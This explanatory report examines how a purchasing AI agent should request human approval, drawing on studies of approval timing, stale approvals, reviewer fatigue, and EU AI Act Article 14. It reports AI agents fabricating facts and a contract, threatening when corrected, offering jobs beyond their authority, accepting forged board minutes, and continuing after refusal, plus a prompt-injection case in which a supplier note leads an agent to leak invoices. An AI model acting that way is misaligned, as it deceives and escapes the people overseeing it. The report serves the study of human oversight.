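*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP) (2026)* adds a default answer, which the agent uses if nobody replies in time. Its example is a customer with two orders who mentions cancelling only one. A default can work for small gaps in information, such as whether to list prices with or without tax. For an approval, the only safe default is no, since the lack of a reply doesn't count as permission.

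Letting the agent continue is better for the pump maker, as long as the company limits what it may do in the meantime. Some of the work may turn out to be useless. In the office tasks that Gulati and colleagues studied, a fully informed agent would not have taken up to 21.7% of the actions an agent took before a late answer. Such actions waste a little computing time when the agent works only with its own files, but they also waste suppliers' time when it keeps writing to them.

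If the agent keeps negotiating with Firm A while it waits for approval and lets the other quotations expire, the manager will again have only one realistic choice. Until the manager answers, the agent should therefore do only work that would be harmless if the manager said no. It may compare quotations, read certificates and draft the contract. It shouldn't turn down a supplier, raise Firm A's hopes or ask anyone to prepare samples.

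### Approvals that go out of date

An approval may no longer be justified if the facts change before the agent acts on it. For example, another agent may spend the rest of a shared budget while the manager decides. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) calls this a stale approval.

Peng and Wu compared several remedies in a test with one payment awaiting approval, 16 unrelated payments and one rival payment from the same budget. When the software held every payment until the person answered, the approval stayed valid but none of the unrelated payments went through. When it let the others proceed and checked the budget again afterwards, all 16 went through, but the rival payment used up the money, so the approval could not be used. When it reserved the money as it requested approval, all 16 went through, the software refused the rival payment, and the approval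 stayed valid.

Peng and Wu also simulated 256 purchases with shared budgets and stock, without using a language model. Two existing tools for controlling agents let through 12.6 and 41.4 purchases on average that were no longer justified after the facts changed. Their prototype let through none.

Even if the pump maker reserves budget for a purchase, the supplier may change its price unless it has agreed to hold it. The agent should tell the manager when each quotation expires and, if the manager is away, ask the supplier whether it will hold its price for another week. Prices and other conditions are more likely to change over a longer wait, which is also a reason not to collect approvals long before the agent needs them.

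If the present supplier drops its price rise or Firm A no longer wants the drawings, the agent should withdraw or correct its request before the manager reads it. If the manager has already agreed, the agent should check the facts again just before it acts. For example, if Firm A asks the agent to send the drawings to a subcontractor instead, the agent has to ask the manager again, because the manager approved a different recipient.

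## Whether the manager's approval is a real check

Even if the pump maker's agent asks at the right moment, the manager may simply agree to whatever it proposes. Zhu and Cai similarly warn that having a takeover button available doesn't prove that a person has effective control.

### Formal and real authority

The economic model in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (effective control over the decision). A manager with formal authority can always overrule a subordinate, but has little reason to do so if the subordinate knows much more and wants roughly the same things.

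In the model, a manager and a subordinate choose among several projects, such as possible seal suppliers. At first, neither knows which is best. The manager finds out with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. (These letters have different meanings in the cost rule.) If the manager finds out, the manager chooses their own favourite. If only the subordinate finds out, the subordinate proposes their own favourite and the manager accepts it. If neither finds out, they choose no project.

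Let B be the manager's profit from the manager's favourite project, and b the subordinate's private benefit from the subordinate's favourite. The manager can expect a share α of B when the subordinate's favourite wins, and the subordinate can expect a share β of b when the manager's does. Finding out costs them g_P(E) and g_A(e) in effort. Their payoffs are

Manager: u_P = E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B − g_P(E)

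Subordinate: u_A = E × β × b + (1 − E) × e × b − g_A(e)

The subordinate has real authority with probability (1 − E) × e. If E is 0.2 and e is 0.9, the subordinate in effect decides 72% of the time and the manager 20%. When the manager is overloaded or the decision is urgent, the manager has less time to investigate, so E falls and the subordinate's share grows. Even a diligent manager who knows nothing about the projects does better by accepting the proposal than by picking one blindly, because some of the projects are very bad.

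Close review also has a cost. The subordinate puts in effort up to the point where

(1 − E) × b = g_A′(e),

where g_A′(e) is the cost of a little more effort. The more often the manager is likely to overrule the subordinate, the less the subordinate gains from investigating, so e falls.

This matters a great deal for a human buyer and hardly at all for software. Suppose the best supplier is worth $40,000 a year to the manager, and the subordinate's favourite is worth 70% of that on average. Assume that a human buyer's e is 1 − E, while an AI agent's e stays at 0.9 however closely anyone reviews it. Before subtracting the cost of the manager's own effort, the company can expect:

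| Manager's chance of finding out (E) | With a human buyer | With an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $28,000 | $25,200 |
| 0.2 | $25,920 | $28,160 |
| 0.6 | $28,480 | $34,080 |

With these invented figures, a little review of the human buyer is worse than none and a lot gains only $480, whereas every level of review helps with the AI agent.

Aghion and Tirole show that a firm does best when its managers have more subordinates than they can comfortably supervise, because subordinates can then trust their managers not to interfere. That argument depends on encouraging initiative, so it gives the pump maker no reason to overload the manager of an AI agent.

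Other parts of the model do apply to software. An agent told to cut costs may favour the cheapest seal maker when the manager would prefer one with a second factory, so α is below 1. The manager also gains less from investigating as e rises, so a better-informed agent will probably get less scrutiny. Human subordinates may hide information that would help a manager overrule them. An AI agent has no career to protect, but it can leave out the same information by accident.

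Aghion and Tirole also describe a case in which an uninformed manager keeps some influence. If one of the projects would lose money, the manager can withhold approval until the subordinate supplies verifiable information that rules that project out. The pump maker's manager could do this by refusing to consider any contract without test results.

### Project Vend

Anthropic and Andon Labs tested several forms of approval on an agent that ran a shop. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (June 2025) covers the first phase, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small self-service shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and looked for suppliers. It was good at finding them. When an employee asked for Chocomel, a Dutch chocolate milk, it quickly found two sellers of Dutch products.

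According to Anthropic, Claudius's tool for emailing wholesalers could not send real emails, and Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling Claudius. Willison, in *Project Vend*, writes instead that people intercepted and reviewed the emails before they went out. Anthropic's account is the better one to follow because Anthropic ran the experiment. The first phase therefore provides no evidence about how real suppliers react to an agent.

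Claudius's errors show why a manager should check what an agent's request is based on. Claudius invented a conversation about restocking with someone named Sarah at Andon Labs, but there was no such person. When a real employee corrected it, Claudius threatened to look for another restocking service. It also claimed to have signed a contract in person at the home address of the cartoon family the Simpsons. If it had asked a manager to approve a change of supplier that night, its reasons could have sounded sensible but been false.

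A second report, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), appeared in December. Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. It had a browser for checking prices and comparing suppliers, a system for tracking orders, and a display of what it had paid for each item. Anthropic gave it no payment tool, so that it had to check with a human before buying anything. The shop mostly stopped losing money.

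Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI "CEO" called Seymour Cash, which set targets and approved or refused its financial requests. Seymour refused more than 100 requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and each refund or credit cost the shop the whole sale. Anthropic suspects that the shop made money despite Seymour. It gives more credit to a rule that required Claudius to research prices and delivery times before quoting them.

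Seymour also failed to notice that a proposed deal was illegal. An engineer asked Claudius to agree in advance on a price for a large quantity of onions in January. Seymour called the idea brilliant and proposed 400 pounds at $0.65 each, with the two sides settling any difference from the market price. Another staff member then pointed out that a 1958 US law bans onion futures, and Seymour cancelled the plan.

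In another incident, an employee reported that people were taking items without paying. Claudius asked the employee to become its security officer and offered $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. When a colleague said Claudius had no authority to employ anyone, it replied that the CEO would have had to approve the hire anyway.

The human check on purchases didn't cover either case, because Claudius could offer a job or a price guarantee without paying for anything. Colleagues who happened to read the messages caught both mistakes. The pump maker's agent could likewise make its 12-month promise by email even if a manager carefully reviewed every payment.

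Human approval did not prevent strange purchases either. The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025) describes a trial in the newspaper's own office. In the first version, the reporter Joanna Stern had to approve each purchase, yet the machine still ended up stocking a PlayStation 5, bottles of wine and a live fish. The journalists were trying to make the agent fail, so Stern presumably had little wish to refuse. In the second version, Claudius could place orders of up to $80 alone, with Seymour in charge. One of Stern's colleagues presented forged board minutes suspending Seymour's powers. Seymour first demanded confirmation from named people, then discussed the minutes with Claudius and accepted them.

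### When another AI gives the approval

Anthropic notes that Seymour and Claudius ran on the same underlying model and shared many blind spots. They also chatted, sometimes all night, which gave Claudius many chances to persuade Seymour. A company that lets one AI approve another's purchases could easily repeat both mistakes.

*How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a more successful AI reviewer in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. This reviewer is a classifier that judges each risky action before it takes effect. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. In tests, it blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted.

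In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to a program) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. An AI reviewer for purchasing could make the same error by treating a manager's instruction to "follow up with Firm A" as permission for the agent to attach the drawings. It could still help the pump maker catch doubtful emails, as long as a person approves promises and confidential disclosures.

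### How often people say yes, and what they miss

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the coding agent accept 97% of its permission prompts. This could mean that nearly all the prompts are harmless, so Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An AI reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

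Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these figures to explain why it was making the AI reviewer the default. The testers also had no project to protect, while a purchasing manager who will have to live with a bad seal contract has more reason to read it. But even a much better rate than 13.6% would fall short of the 80% assumed earlier for the pump maker. At 13.6%, asking about the drawings would avoid $272 of expected loss instead of $1,600. The agent should still ask, since a request costs $30, but $1,728 of the original $2,000 expected loss would remain.

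The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them. A plan gives people something to disagree with, and they see far fewer plans than prompts. The pump maker's manager would get about three requests for the whole seal purchase, each about a real choice, so the manager may stay more attentive than a programmer would.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes a similar case for treating attention as a limited budget. It compares a reviewer who gets five requests a day with one who gets five hundred and, by the three-hundredth, is likely to approve a malicious action out of habit. This is an illustration, not a measurement, but it is consistent with the fall from 17% to 5%.

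Too many prompts can also lead people to give up on approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. Users had switched on automatic approval in 80 of these, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without making its effect clear.

Experienced users seem to approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often, according to an Anthropic study described in Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. Interrupting works less well in purchasing, because a supplier may already have read the agent's email. Kai, an engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, sensibly lets the agent code without approvals but personally checks each of its reviews of colleagues' work.

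A long run of approvals may also reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving, as Salerno and colleagues point out, so it isn't a good reason to raise the agent's limits.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law, under *Article 14*, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces.

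*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications of naming this bias explicitly. Awareness alone may not help much. Anthropic's testers knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what, and most still approved the dangerous command.

Article 14 probably doesn't apply to the pump maker's agent, because it covers only high-risk systems. National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples of high-risk uses, but not buying seals from another company. A purchasing agent could be closer to high-risk if it selected individual freelancers, because the employment category includes access to self-employment.

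The rules for these uses don't apply yet either. An amendment in July 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028. The pump maker can still use Article 14 as a standard for its own approvals, in particular by checking whether the manager understands what the agent can get wrong and is able to stop it.

### What an approval request needs

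An approval request can be accurate and still leave out what matters for the decision. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who lets an agent send an auditor only summary totals. Malicious instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the user can't see the problem without knowing how the agent made the file.

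The researchers asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse 12 such requests each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four displays:

| What reviewers saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original instruction and a log in time order as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
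| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. It is uncertain whether organising those facts helped further, because the adjusted difference was a fall of 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point fall to a 3.8-point rise. Even with the best display, reviewers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. Real managers might do worse, since few expect half their requests to be unsafe.

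Hossain and colleagues base the best display on four principles. It should repeat the user's original instruction word for word, show the exact action, state the combined effect of that action and earlier ones, and let the reviewer check each claim. A purchasing manager also needs to see the alternatives and what the agent has already told the supplier. When the seal contract is ready to sign, the request might read:

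> I need you to decide whether to sign the attached contract with Firm A. When we started, you wrote, "Find a cheaper seal maker, but don't leave us dependent on one factory." The contract commits us to buy our seals from Firm A for 12 months, at a cost of about $158,400, and renews for another year unless we cancel 60 days before it ends. If you sign, we will stop buying from our present supplier and depend on Firm A's only factory. Firm B has two factories and would cost about $5,000 a year more than Firm A, but we would need three months to test its seals. Staying with our present supplier would cost $37,800 a year more than Firm A. With your approval, we have given Firm A our volume range and the drawing of the seal space. I told it last week that we hoped to decide this month, but we have not promised to sign. The test results and all our messages are attached. You can sign, refuse,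 change the terms or ask me for more information. If you refuse, I will tell Firm A and will not contact other seal makers unless you ask me to. If you do not answer, I will not accept the offer, which expires on the 30th.

The manager's own words are included because nothing in the contract alone conflicts with them. The conflict appears only when the manager also knows that Firm A has one factory and that the company will drop its present supplier. As with notices, software should fill in the facts instead of the agent, because an agent that can invent "Sarah" can also invent a test result.

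The manager must also be able to refuse without stopping production. If the company has let its stock of seals run down and told its present supplier it is leaving, the manager can hardly say no. The agent should keep the present supplier available until someone signs. The manager should also have more choices than yes and no. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Amazon's Bedrock Agents, which can ask a person to confirm an action or hand over control so the person can change the details. The pump maker's manager could use the second option to strike out the automatic renewal.

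A refusal also has to stop the agent. Salerno and colleagues interviewed someone who had turned down several requests, only to see the agent continue by another approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still keeping within the limit. At the pump maker, a refusal could cover this contract, all contact with Firm A or all new suppliers. The request should state which, and the mail system should block messages that go against the refusal.

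The company can test whether its manager catches errors before approving contracts. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output and counting how many the reviewer finds. The pump maker could tell the manager that it will occasionally do this, then include a draft contract with the wrong quantity or a missing cancellation date. Ten such tests would give only a rough answer. If the manager caught eight of the errors, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. The test drafts must never leave the company, because a seal maker that received one could accept it.
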